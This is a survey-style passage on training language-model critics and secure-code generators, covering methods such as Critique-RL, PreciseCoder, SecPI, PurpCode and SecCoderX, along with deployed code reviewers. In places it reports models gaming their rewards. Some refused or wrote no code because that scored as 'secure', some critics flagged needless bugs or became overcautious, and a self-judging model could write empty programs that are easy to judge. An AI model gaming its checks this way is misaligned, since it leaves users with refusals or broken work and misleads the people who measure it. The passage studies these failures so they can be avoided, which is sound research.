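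For tasks without tests, a model can compare the revision with the original. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The model that wrote the answer produces *M* = 5 revisions for each critique, and the reward is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j$$

where *s*ⱼ is 1 if a judge model prefers revision *j* to the original answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge makes each comparison twice with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever answer comes first.

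Yu and colleagues trained critics on five kinds of task, including code. They judged each critique in training by its effects, and used GPT-4 to judge the final results. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, the preference rate for revised code rose from 73.1% before training to 78.3%. With LLaMA-2-7B, it rose from 59.7% to 72.5%. Training the same critics on a model's direct preferences between critiques worked less well, giving rates of 70.5% and 62.1% respectively.

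The critics reviewed answers from several models, sometimes including the one they had been trained from. All of these models are now very old. GPT-4 might prefer a revision because it is longer or tidier, although Yu and colleagues also report gains on two sets of programming tasks with tests. Even when a revision is better, the critique may have been inaccurate, as Bai and colleagues found with chatbot answers.

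### Helpful critics that misjudge the answer

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what critics learn from this kind of reward, using maths problems rather than code or security tasks. The critic labelled an answer correct or incorrect and generated advice, and a separate model with the same starting point revised the answer.

When the researchers rewarded the critic only for correct revisions, it became too cautious. It led the other model to abandon fewer correct answers, but it also tended to leave wrong ones alone. When they gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic fixed more mistakes but also led the other model to abandon more correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

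The results for CTRL fit this explanation. The critic's score for telling working programs from failing ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6 after initial fine-tuning, but then only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning based on the revisions.

Xi and colleagues' solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it gets a reward only for correctly judging the original answer. In the second, the reward is

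$$R_{\text{revision}} + 0.2 \times R_{\text{judgement}}$$

where each *R* is 1 if the revision or the judgement is correct and 0 otherwise. A penalty also keeps the critic from changing too much from the first stage. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems.

| Critic | MATH: correct after revision | MATH: correct judgements | GSM8K: correct after revision | GSM8K: correct judgements |
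|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

Judgement improved much more than the revised answers did. On a third set of problems, Critique-RL raised the share of correct answers only from 63.4% to 65.8%. Removing the judgement reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered a smaller model's MATH score by 1.3 points, so their benefit was also modest.

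*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same distinction to train a critic of web pages. The critic receives one reward for identifying which requirements the code fails and another for helping to fix the code.

### Rewards that teach models to invent bugs

A reward for passing tests can also make models worse at recognising correct code. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to repair programs with a known single-line bug. These models edit the code instead of writing a critique, but each edit implies that something was wrong. When the only reward was for passing the tests, the models were not penalised for unnecessary edits as long as the program still worked.

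PreciseCoder adds a reward for accurate edits. To check an edit, the system takes the reference repair, replaces the part that fixes one bug with the model's edit, and runs the tests again. Recall is the share of bugs the model repaired, and precision is the share of its edited lines that were necessary for the repairs. The model is again scored against known bugs, but here a program does the scoring.

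The researchers also gave the models 1,512 correct programs and asked for fixes, in which case the right response was to change nothing.

| Model | Repaired programs that pass | Precision of edits | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% | 49.8% | 31.1% |
| trained with tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| trained with PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 48.0% |

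When trained with test results as the only reward, the model repaired more programs but also changed more programs that were already correct. The effect was larger in a 4-billion-parameter model, which left 30.6% of correct programs unchanged before this training and 19.3% afterwards. PreciseCoder raised that figure to 48.0%, although its training never included a correct program. Even the best models changed about half of the correct programs. The wording of the request may explain some of these changes, since asking for a fix implies that there is a bug.

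This is some of the strongest recent evidence that training can reduce a model's false alarms without making it find fewer bugs. Giving stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning of a small PreciseCoder model also raised the precision of their edits by 4.6 to 12.4 points. The small model was in effect acting as a critic, although the experiment measured only correctness.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give a simple explanation of how the size of a reward can produce too many false alarms or too few. They trained two small models to label short Python programs as correct or buggy. Half of the programs had an inserted bug. A "buggy" verdict earned a reward *r* only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. A "correct" verdict always earned *b*, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs.

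Suppose the program is buggy and the model finds a working input with probability *p*. Reporting the bug earns *pr* on average, while calling the program correct earns *b* for certain. The model should therefore learn to report bugs when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models had *p* = 0.735 before this training. If the two rewards were equal, the ratio would be 0.735, and the model would get more reward by calling every program correct. In the experiments, every model trained with a ratio above 1 kept reporting bugs, while ratios far enough below 1 made the models call most buggy programs correct.

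Increasing the reward for bugs helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 2, both models recognised correct programs about as often as before. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, even though falsely reporting a bug could never earn a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by saying that learning to call one program "buggy" also makes the model more likely to call others buggy. The programs were very simple, but anyone who rewards a critic for finding vulnerabilities would have to strike a similar balance.

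### Models that judge whether code works

Some recent systems only decide whether code is correct, which avoids the problem of scoring advice. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 88% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests, and 67% of the time when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of them. Vulnerable programs often pass every functional test, so they may be even harder to rule out, but *Aletheia* doesn't test them.

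Other models wrote the programs, and the trained judge still chose correctly 84% of the time when stronger models had written them. Long reasoning was important, since a 14-billion-parameter model trained to give shorter explanations reached only 63% on the easier lists.

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model to read the full record of a coding agent's work and decide whether the agent, which used a different model, had solved the task. Accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, about 66% of the agent's attempts had succeeded, so always answering "solved" would have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned model.

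More importantly, the model became better at recognising failures. Before training, it identified only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. Afterwards, it identified 64% of them, and 69% of the attempts it rejected had failed.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Most of these critics judge code written by another model or by a copy of themselves. If one model both writes and judges the code, training can go wrong in ways that don't arise when a separate model writes it. In *V1* (2026), a model learns to write solutions and to compare its own solutions. Without safeguards, it could learn to give every solution the same middling score. If the training used pairs of wrong solutions, the model could also start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, because those are easy to judge correctly.

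*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a coder and a critic on the same test results. As a safeguard, the coder learns from the critic only when the critic's predictions agree with the tests. On eight sets of programming tasks, this worked better than training the coder without a critic, but again the tests covered only correctness.

A critic used in training may also help a model make fewer mistakes on its first attempt. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model repeatedly revises its answers using feedback from a trained critic, which stays fixed. The model's first attempts improved too, even when no critic was present, although it was rewarded only for a correct final answer and could have relied on the feedback to fix poor drafts.

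Applying this to security would require a reward that detects vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a model to provide that reward and uses it to train the code-writing model.

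## Experiments that train models to write secure code

A trained critic still has to review every new program. Developers can instead train the model that writes the code, so that its first attempt is secure even when users don't ask for security. Patir and colleagues distinguish this kind of training from putting security advice in the prompt, constraining the model's output as it writes, and revising the finished program.

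The methods differ mainly in where their training signal comes from. The earliest used programmers' own fixes. Later ones used a static analyser's findings, written rules, a model's analysis of the task, or a second model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. The researchers trained open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, most of them now very old, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about current models.

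### Human fixes and an analyser's verdict

SafeCoder, published in 2024, trains models on vulnerable code from GitHub paired with the programmers' fixes. These pairs are mixed with ordinary examples that teach a model to follow instructions. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that 145 million commits yielded only 465 suitable pairs, partly because programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit any code.

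*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-14B. The share of secure answers on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL, rose from 40% to 98%. But the share of answers to CWEval's Python tasks that were both correct and secure fell from 48% to 20%. The model also answered 26% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, down from 90%. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of SafeCoder's apparent security came from refusing to answer, because a refusal contains no code for an analyser to flag.

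ProSec, the method of Xu and colleagues, deals with the shortage of examples by getting the model to make the mistakes itself:

1. A general-purpose model takes an ordinary programming task and a type of weakness, and rewrites the task so that the weakness becomes likely.
2. The model in training writes several programs for the new task.
3. A static analyser flags the insecure ones. The model gets each of these back with a description of the flaw and rewrites it.
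4. The analyser checks the rewrites, and training makes the model prefer the clean version to the flagged one.

In one example, the original task was to find the first non-repeating character in a string. The rewritten task was to build a web page that does this and also displays the visitor's text, which makes cross-site scripting possible. Tasks like this produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones.

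A model trained only on these pairs might start cleaning text everywhere, even in a program that just prints to the programmer's own screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs in which the task is ordinary and the preferred answer is plain code without the defence. PreciseCoder's penalty for needless edits also addresses the problem of teaching a model when to leave code alone.

On CyberSecEval, models trained with ProSec were 25% to 35% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data. Both CyberSecEval and ProSec's training use a static analyser. ProSec is only partly self-critique, because the model repairs its own code but the analyser finds the flaws.

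### Written rules

Liu and colleagues argue that a model should learn security rules explicitly instead of inferring them from pairs of good and bad code. Their method, PurpCode, has two stages. In the first, a model answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, including an explanation of the weakness each request is likely to bring out. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the model should recall the rule about checking input and choose the safe loader. The researchers generate eight answers to each request and keep one that passes their checks. They then fine-tune the model on that answer, removing the specific rules from the prompt and leaving only a short general reminder.

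The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 tasks. For the security tasks, the reward depends on CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser. With simple pass-or-fail rewards, models learned that writing no code is always "secure", so Liu and colleagues gave full marks only to answers that contained code, and 0.8 to refusals. The code still didn't have to work to earn full marks. They included separate coding tasks with functional tests to preserve the model's ordinary ability.

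These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure according to CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, secure according to CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python, working and secure | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, ordinary coding | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+, ordinary coding | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

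PurpCode did little harm to the model's ordinary coding and made it refuse fewer harmless requests, so it avoided SafeCoder's worst problem. The model improved greatly on CodeLMSec but barely on CWEval. Its CWEval scores move in steps of four points, which suggests it was scored on about 25 tasks, so the entire gain there may come from a single program.

The model usually writes its own training examples in the first stage. But the prompt specifies which weakness to avoid and outside tools select which answers to keep, so the model isn't really criticising itself.

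The paper's case study also shows how hard it can be to judge a model's answer. In a task that involved running user-supplied code, a larger model noted the danger but accepted it because the user had asked for the feature. *PurpCode* presents its own model's answer, which isolates the code and allows only trusted snippets chosen in advance, as both safe and complete, though a user who wanted to run arbitrary code might not consider it complete.

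### A teacher that looks for the flaw

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of all these methods to teaching a model to draft, criticise and revise. It trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. One of these, QwQ 32B, was asked to write a function that produces a welcome message for a web page. It inserted the visitor's name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. When the request included a security reminder, the model thought about security but only removed the spaces around the name.

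The training has three steps:

1. A language model searches a tenth of a public collection of coding problems for ones where a plausible solution could have a security weakness. This produced 1,327 problems, all in Python and mostly easy.
2. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem once. Its prompt tells it to identify possible weaknesses, write working code, and then make sure the code contains none of those weaknesses and still works.
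3. The researchers fine-tune the student model on the problem, the teacher's reasoning and the teacher's code, but leave out the security prompt.

The student's training data omits the prompt that asks for a security analysis, so the student sees an ordinary request followed by the analysis and learns to do it without being asked. Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way costs less than $100. Wang and colleagues don't test the teacher's code, and they leave filtering based on such tests to future work.

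The table shows joint rates on CWEval. The first three columns are for untrained models, and the last is for trained models that received an ordinary request. (The "D" models are versions of Qwen and Llama that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output.)

| Model | Ordinary request | With a security reminder | With the teacher's prompt | After SecPI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
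| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

All four models improved in tests that attacked their code, as well as in checks by an analyser. On BaxBench, QwQ 32B's joint rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0%, and the other three gained about two points each. The baseline for each model is a version first trained on the benchmark's unusual format, because the original models produced too few working applications to measure.

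The teacher's prompt raised QwQ 32B's score on CWEval nearly as much as the training did. So for this model, the training mainly made the prompt unnecessary, which is still useful because few users would know to write it. The other three models scored 2.5 to 6 points higher after training than with the prompt. Some of that difference may come from imitating a stronger model.

The trained models also wrote working programs less often. On CWEval, QwQ 32B's conditional rate rose from 57.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from about 84% to 71%. That share fell by 5 to 11 points for the other three models. Prompting models to critique their own code had the same side effect, but here the gain in security was large enough to outweigh it.

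The training had mixed effects on other programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of problems unrelated to security, QwQ 32B lost 6.8 points and Qwen 14B-D lost 7.0, while the other two models gained about two points each. When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B on only 437 examples, it already showed most of the gain in security and most of the loss in ordinary coding, so using fewer examples isn't an easy way to avoid that loss.

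### Broad and specific prompts as sources of training examples

Wang and colleagues also compared three prompts for the teacher. The first was a reminder that the code should be secure and contain no vulnerabilities. The second, their own, was an instruction to look for possible weaknesses, without naming any. The third named the weaknesses that each task could lead to.

The untrained QwQ 32B did best when the prompt named the weakness, and second best with the researchers' own prompt. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that an analysis of the weaknesses in a particular task helps a model much more than a general request for secure code.

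After training, the order changed. A student model that learned from the researchers' prompt wrote much more secure code than one that learned from examples in which the prompt had named the weakness. The second student also did much worse than an untrained model that was told the weakness.

Wang and colleagues explain that a teacher model that is given the weakness in advance skips the search for it. If the prompt mentions cross-site scripting, the teacher's reasoning starts there and goes straight to encoding the visitor's name. The student model gets only a request for a welcome message, so it needs to learn how to get from "this text will appear on a web page" to "this could allow cross-site scripting", a step the teacher's reasoning leaves out.

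This explanation is plausible, and one of the trained model's answers shows the missing step. While writing the welcome message in C, the model worked on how much memory the text would need. It then reread the task, noticed that the message would appear in a web page, identified the risk and changed its plan. But the comparison used only one model and one benchmark, and the researchers support their explanation with an example rather than a separate test.

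Another experiment fits the same explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the whole process on coding problems chosen because they had no security relevance. QwQ 32B's joint rate rose by 7.6 points, about half the usual 14-point gain, so practice in looking for weaknesses seems to help even when there is little to find. With competition puzzles, which don't resemble everyday software, the joint rate fell by 2.3 points.

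PurpCode's first stage puts the relevant weakness in the prompt, so the same problem might explain why rule learning alone added so little. SecPI's direct comparison with PurpCode can't confirm or rule this out. On CWEval in all languages, PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model had a joint rate of 30.9%, half that of QwQ 32B after SecPI training. But PurpCode started from a model without reasoning training, and QwQ 32B already scored 48.2% before SecPI training.

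The result is encouraging for vague standards. The researchers' prompt doesn't define "secure" or specify which flaws matter, but it does include a procedure for working that out. Kundu and colleagues had found that training a chatbot with a broad principle could work about as well as training it with specific ones. Here the model learned more from the broader instruction than from the specific one, although the broader one worked less well as a prompt.

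### Transfer to other languages and weaknesses

SecPI's training problems were all in Python, but the models also improved on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. QwQ 32B's joint rate on those tasks rose by 14.0 points, and the other three models gained between 4.5 and 6.1.

Wang and colleagues also trained QwQ 32B only on problems involving injection weaknesses and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. They report large gains in both directions, but the published numbers can't all be right. The gain on memory errors is 9.9 points in the paper's abstract and 8.9 in the table. The table also lists a joint rate of 73.3% and a conditional rate of 51.3% for the same programs, but a joint rate can't exceed the conditional rate. Two rows may have been swapped. Both rates rose whether or not they were, so some transfer probably occurred, but its size is unknown.

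The models' reasoning suggests that a general habit of thinking about security transfers better than knowledge of specific weaknesses. On CWEval, training raised the share of programs for which QwQ 32B's reasoning contained security-related words from 46% to 100%. The share for which it contained words connected with the relevant weakness rose from 15% to 52%. Searching for keywords is a crude measure, though, and a model can avoid a flaw without naming it.

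### Repairs and mistakes as training examples

Two other methods try to teach the model which part of a program matters, since a vulnerability is often in a single line. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SRCode. The researchers began with 3,289 code samples from PrimeVul. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the vulnerable code over several rounds of reflection, and the researchers checked the repairs with CodeQL and by reading a sample. The model in training first learned to detect and repair vulnerabilities, and then was trained to write secure code by reinforcement learning.

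In that last stage, a teacher model marks the parts of each program that defend it. The reward for token *j* (a token is a word or a piece of one) is

$$r_j = r^{\text{orig}}_j + \alpha d_j + \frac{g}{L} v$$

where *r*ᵒʳⁱᵍ is the ordinary reward, *α* is a fixed bonus, and *d*ⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to a defence and 0 otherwise. If the program is vulnerable, *v* is 1, and a penalty *g* is spread evenly over its *L* tokens. The model therefore learns which line earned the bonus, whereas a single score for the whole program wouldn't tell it.

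SRCode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's joint rate on CWEval from 28.9% to 38.5% for the C and C++ tasks and from 45.0% to 54.2% for the Python tasks. Without the token rewards, the C and C++ rate was only 30.8%. Results on two sets of general programming tasks stayed the same or improved. The tests are small, and the 9.6-point gain in C and C++ probably amounts to about five tasks.

In SRCode, a stronger model reflects on its repairs of other people's code, and a teacher judges what the student writes, so the reflection isn't self-critique by the model in training. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge of security limits how good the student's training can be.

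*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Tree-like Self-Play, which trains a model using its own mistakes. The method starts from 1,353 functions that programmers had already repaired. A language model marks the points in each function where a careless programmer might go wrong, such as just before a choice between a copying function that limits the length and one that doesn't. Two security experts who marked a sample agreed closely with each other and with the language model. The model in training receives the code up to a marked point and writes its own continuation. Training then makes the programmer's version more likely and the model's version less likely.

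For each pair, with *y* the programmer's version and *y*′ the model's, the training reduces the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(f(y) - f(y'))}\right), \qquad f(y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where *p* is the probability that the new or old model writes that code. The loss starts at 0.69. With *λ* = 1, it falls to 0.22 if the new model has become twice as likely to write the programmer's version and half as likely to write its own. The new model then supplies the mistakes for the next round.

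The published algorithm doesn't check whether the model's continuation is insecure, so training discourages it even when it is an equally safe alternative. This should happen more often as the model improves, and Chen and colleagues mention that the later examples become less challenging.

The share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that passed CodeQL on 121 Python tasks rose from 55.0% to 75.8%, compared with 73.7% for SafeCoder and 69.6% for self-play without the marked points. For C and C++, a language model counted the vulnerabilities. The security tasks had no functional tests, but CodeLlama's ordinary coding ability hardly changed.

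Chen and colleagues also claim that training on C and C++ made models write more secure code in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. Yet their vulnerability counts for CodeLlama in those languages are the same as those for C and C++: 115 before training, 103 with plain self-play, and 94 with their method. Two different sets of tasks would be very unlikely to give the same three numbers, so the evidence for transfer between languages is doubtful.

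The method worked best on flaws where the dangerous choice and its consequences are close together. It was weaker on memory errors where the two are far apart, such as using memory after releasing it. Similarly, agents in LSCBench did best when the defence was local. Chen and colleagues' model learns from its own failures, but it never explains them, and both the warning and the correct answer come from outside the model.

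### A trained vulnerability scorer

Static analysers are slow and often need complete programs, so they are hard to use for scoring the huge number of answers that reinforcement learning produces. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, which replaces the analyser with a model trained to score code. This model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on datasets of known vulnerabilities, first with explanations written by GPT-4.1 and then with reinforcement learning. It receives a program and the type of weakness to look for, so it doesn't have to search for every possible flaw.

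The scorer makes a lot of mistakes. Across four datasets, its average precision was 59% and its average recall was 81%. On PrimeVul, its precision was 50%. If half of the PrimeVul functions were vulnerable, as the other models' scores suggest, the scorer flagged about 81% of the vulnerable functions and 80% of the safe ones. It did much better on R2Vul, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 71%.

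The reward also has to stop the model from deleting risky features. The researchers had no functional tests for their 24,000 training tasks, so they rewarded code that resembled what the model would have written before training:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{secure}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{secure}} \times r_{\text{length}} \times (1 + s)$$

A program that the scorer labels secure gets *r*(secure) = 2. One close in length to the old answer gets *r*(length) = 1, and *s* measures how similar its structure is to the old answer's, from 0 to 1. Correct formatting earns 1. A secure program of normal length with *s* = 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6, while an insecure one earns 2. An empty program counts as secure, but its length score is −2, so it earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3.

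Checking that a new answer resembles the old one is a poor substitute for testing it, because the old one may not have worked. The check does suit flaws that a programmer can fix with a small addition. Scores on two sets of ordinary coding tasks rose by 2 to 5 points for all three models. On the security tasks, only secure programs earned credit, equal to the share of functional tests each passed. On CWEval this score rose from 30.4% to 34.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.9% to 34.3% for the 7B version, but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B.

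The paper's main reported improvement of about 10% is relative to the models before training, and most of it comes from CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked. SecCoderX uses a critic in training, but the critic is a separate model that is told what to look for.

### Which gains survive security tests

The table combines the CWEval results. The rows labelled "partial credit" come from the SecCoderX paper and use its more lenient score. Tree-like Self-Play is missing because Chen and colleagues didn't test it on CWEval.

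| Method | Model and tasks | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | Liu and colleagues | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, partial credit | SecCoderX's makers | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| ProSec | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | Liu and colleagues | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| ProSec | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, partial credit | SecCoderX's makers | 32.9% | 25.0% |
| PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | Its makers | 48.0% | 52.0% |
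| SecPI | QwQ 32B | Its makers | 48.2% | 62.2% |
| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, C and C++ | Its makers | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, partial credit | Its makers | 32.9% | 34.3% |

SafeCoder's results are consistently bad, and Quan and colleagues also found lower joint rates for it. ProSec improved results in one comparison and made them considerably worse in the other. The two comparisons used different languages and models, and teams often have more trouble getting a rival's method to work than their own, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical. SecPI and SRCode have the best results, but so far only their own developers have reported them.

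The baseline in all of these rows is the same model before training, which shows whether training helped but not whether it was the best use of the effort. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) used a tougher baseline, in which an untrained model writes several programs and an automatic ranking based largely on analyser warnings picks one. The paper compared 66 published techniques with this baseline on Gemma 4 31B, including techniques for readability and speed as well as security. Most of them improved on a single attempt by the untrained model, but only one clearly beat the tougher baseline on the quality it was mainly meant to improve, and about one would be expected to do so by chance.

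The security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they raised the share of working, secure code. In a smaller set of experiments on four models, fine-tuning clearly beat the tougher baseline, which generates several programs, only on the number of warnings. This comparison is slightly unfair to training, because the baseline takes more computation with each use, while a trained model needs only one attempt. Still, anyone who can run a few extra attempts may not need these methods.

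### Training a model on its own critiques

SecPI's main results depend on a stronger teacher, but Wang and colleagues also tried training models on their own reasoning. Each model solved the 1,327 problems with the security prompt, and they then trained it on its own output with the prompt removed.

| CWEval and LiveCodeBench results | QwQ 32B, before | QwQ 32B, own reasoning | Qwen 32B-D, before | Qwen 32B-D, own reasoning |
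|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | 48.2% | 56.8% | 46.9% | 47.6% |
| Conditional rate | 57.5% | 74.9% | 63.4% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary coding | 59.4% | 55.8% | 53.2% | 55.3% |

QwQ 32B made a real gain, but a smaller one than with DeepSeek R1 as the teacher. Qwen 32B-D's conditional rate rose by 15 points, but its joint rate rose by less than one because the share of working programs fell from about 74% to 61%. Both models did slightly worse than they had with the security prompt and no training. Training gave them most of the prompt's benefit, but there is no sign that it made them better at criticising code.

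This experiment also can't show whether the review itself mattered. The reasoning combines a list of possible weaknesses, a draft and a review, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a version without the review. Bai and colleagues had found that large chatbots revised their answers about as well without a written critique, so one can't assume that the review helped here.

The training examples are also fixed in advance, so the model gets no information about the flaws in the code it later writes. *PRECEPT* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods for secure code and proposes coding agents that keep learning from their own vulnerabilities by revising a set of principles. Such an agent has to learn from programs that worked but had a security flaw.

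No published study appears to isolate the effect of self-critique training under a vague standard. Wang and colleagues trained a student model on examples a teacher model produced with only a plain security reminder, and trained two models on their own reasoning using a more structured prompt. They don't report what happens when a model learns from its own critiques after being told only to write secure code.

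## Evidence from bug finders and code reviewers in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the correct answers in advance or had tests to find them. Most real code has no answer key, so developers have to decide whether a model's finding is valid. Their decisions are a useful check on the benchmarks, but they depend on how much work a finding creates and how a project distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities.

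### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its coding agent, Codex, to review code as well as write it. The reviewer reads pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

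$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each *C* is a cost. Suppose a bug would cost a developer 100 minutes later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 50 − 15 − 10 = 25 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. At 20%, it is worth 20 − 15 − 16 = −11 minutes, and the reviewer should keep quiet. But if the possible bug is a vulnerability that could cost the company weeks of work, even a 20% chance justifies a comment. The formula doesn't say how large these costs are, so somebody still has to decide what counts as serious.

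OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models to write code. People don't have to read the results of these checks, so false alarms matter less, and the checker can have extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both jobs, since a model trained to pass an oversensitive checker might learn to write overly cautious code.

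Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. With only that context, GPT-5 found many important problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved the results further. The benefit of more context is consistent with the dataset audits, which found that whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the code around it.

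Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

These rates are an imperfect measure of how often the reviewer is right. An author may accept a wrong comment because the suggested change is harmless and Codex can make it in seconds, or ignore a correct one because the code is only for a short experiment. Some correct comments also look wrong at first. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. The very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge the comments found this hard to do for code they hadn't written and didn't maintain.

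An acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues tried to measure this by testing a new reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but Codex's remaining bugs may also just be harder to find. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer overlooked.

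The other danger is that developers treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way.

### What Anthropic's ledger counts

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. It publishes the totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). Most entries show only a coded fingerprint of the details, which keeps unfixed flaws secret but lets outsiders verify later what Anthropic knew.

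The best-known criticism of the project is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He and Anthropic draw very different conclusions from largely the same numbers, partly because the numbers measure different things. Every row of the table except the last comes from Anthropic's update of 2 November.

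| Stage | Findings | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude suspected a vulnerability or made the program crash |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security company examined the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | That company judged the flaw to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The project's maintainers received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix after the report |
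| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | The finding's own entry has that status |
| Exploited | 2 | VulnCheck knows of real attacks using the flaw |

The rows aren't successive stages of one process, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review, and many confirmed findings are still unreported. Anthropic warns that the reports without an outside review may contain false positives.

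Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number reviewed. The reviewed findings are only 17% of the candidates and are probably not a random sample, since Anthropic prioritizes severe findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers probably won't fix. A project may decline to fix a real flaw because, for example, no attacker could normally reach it.

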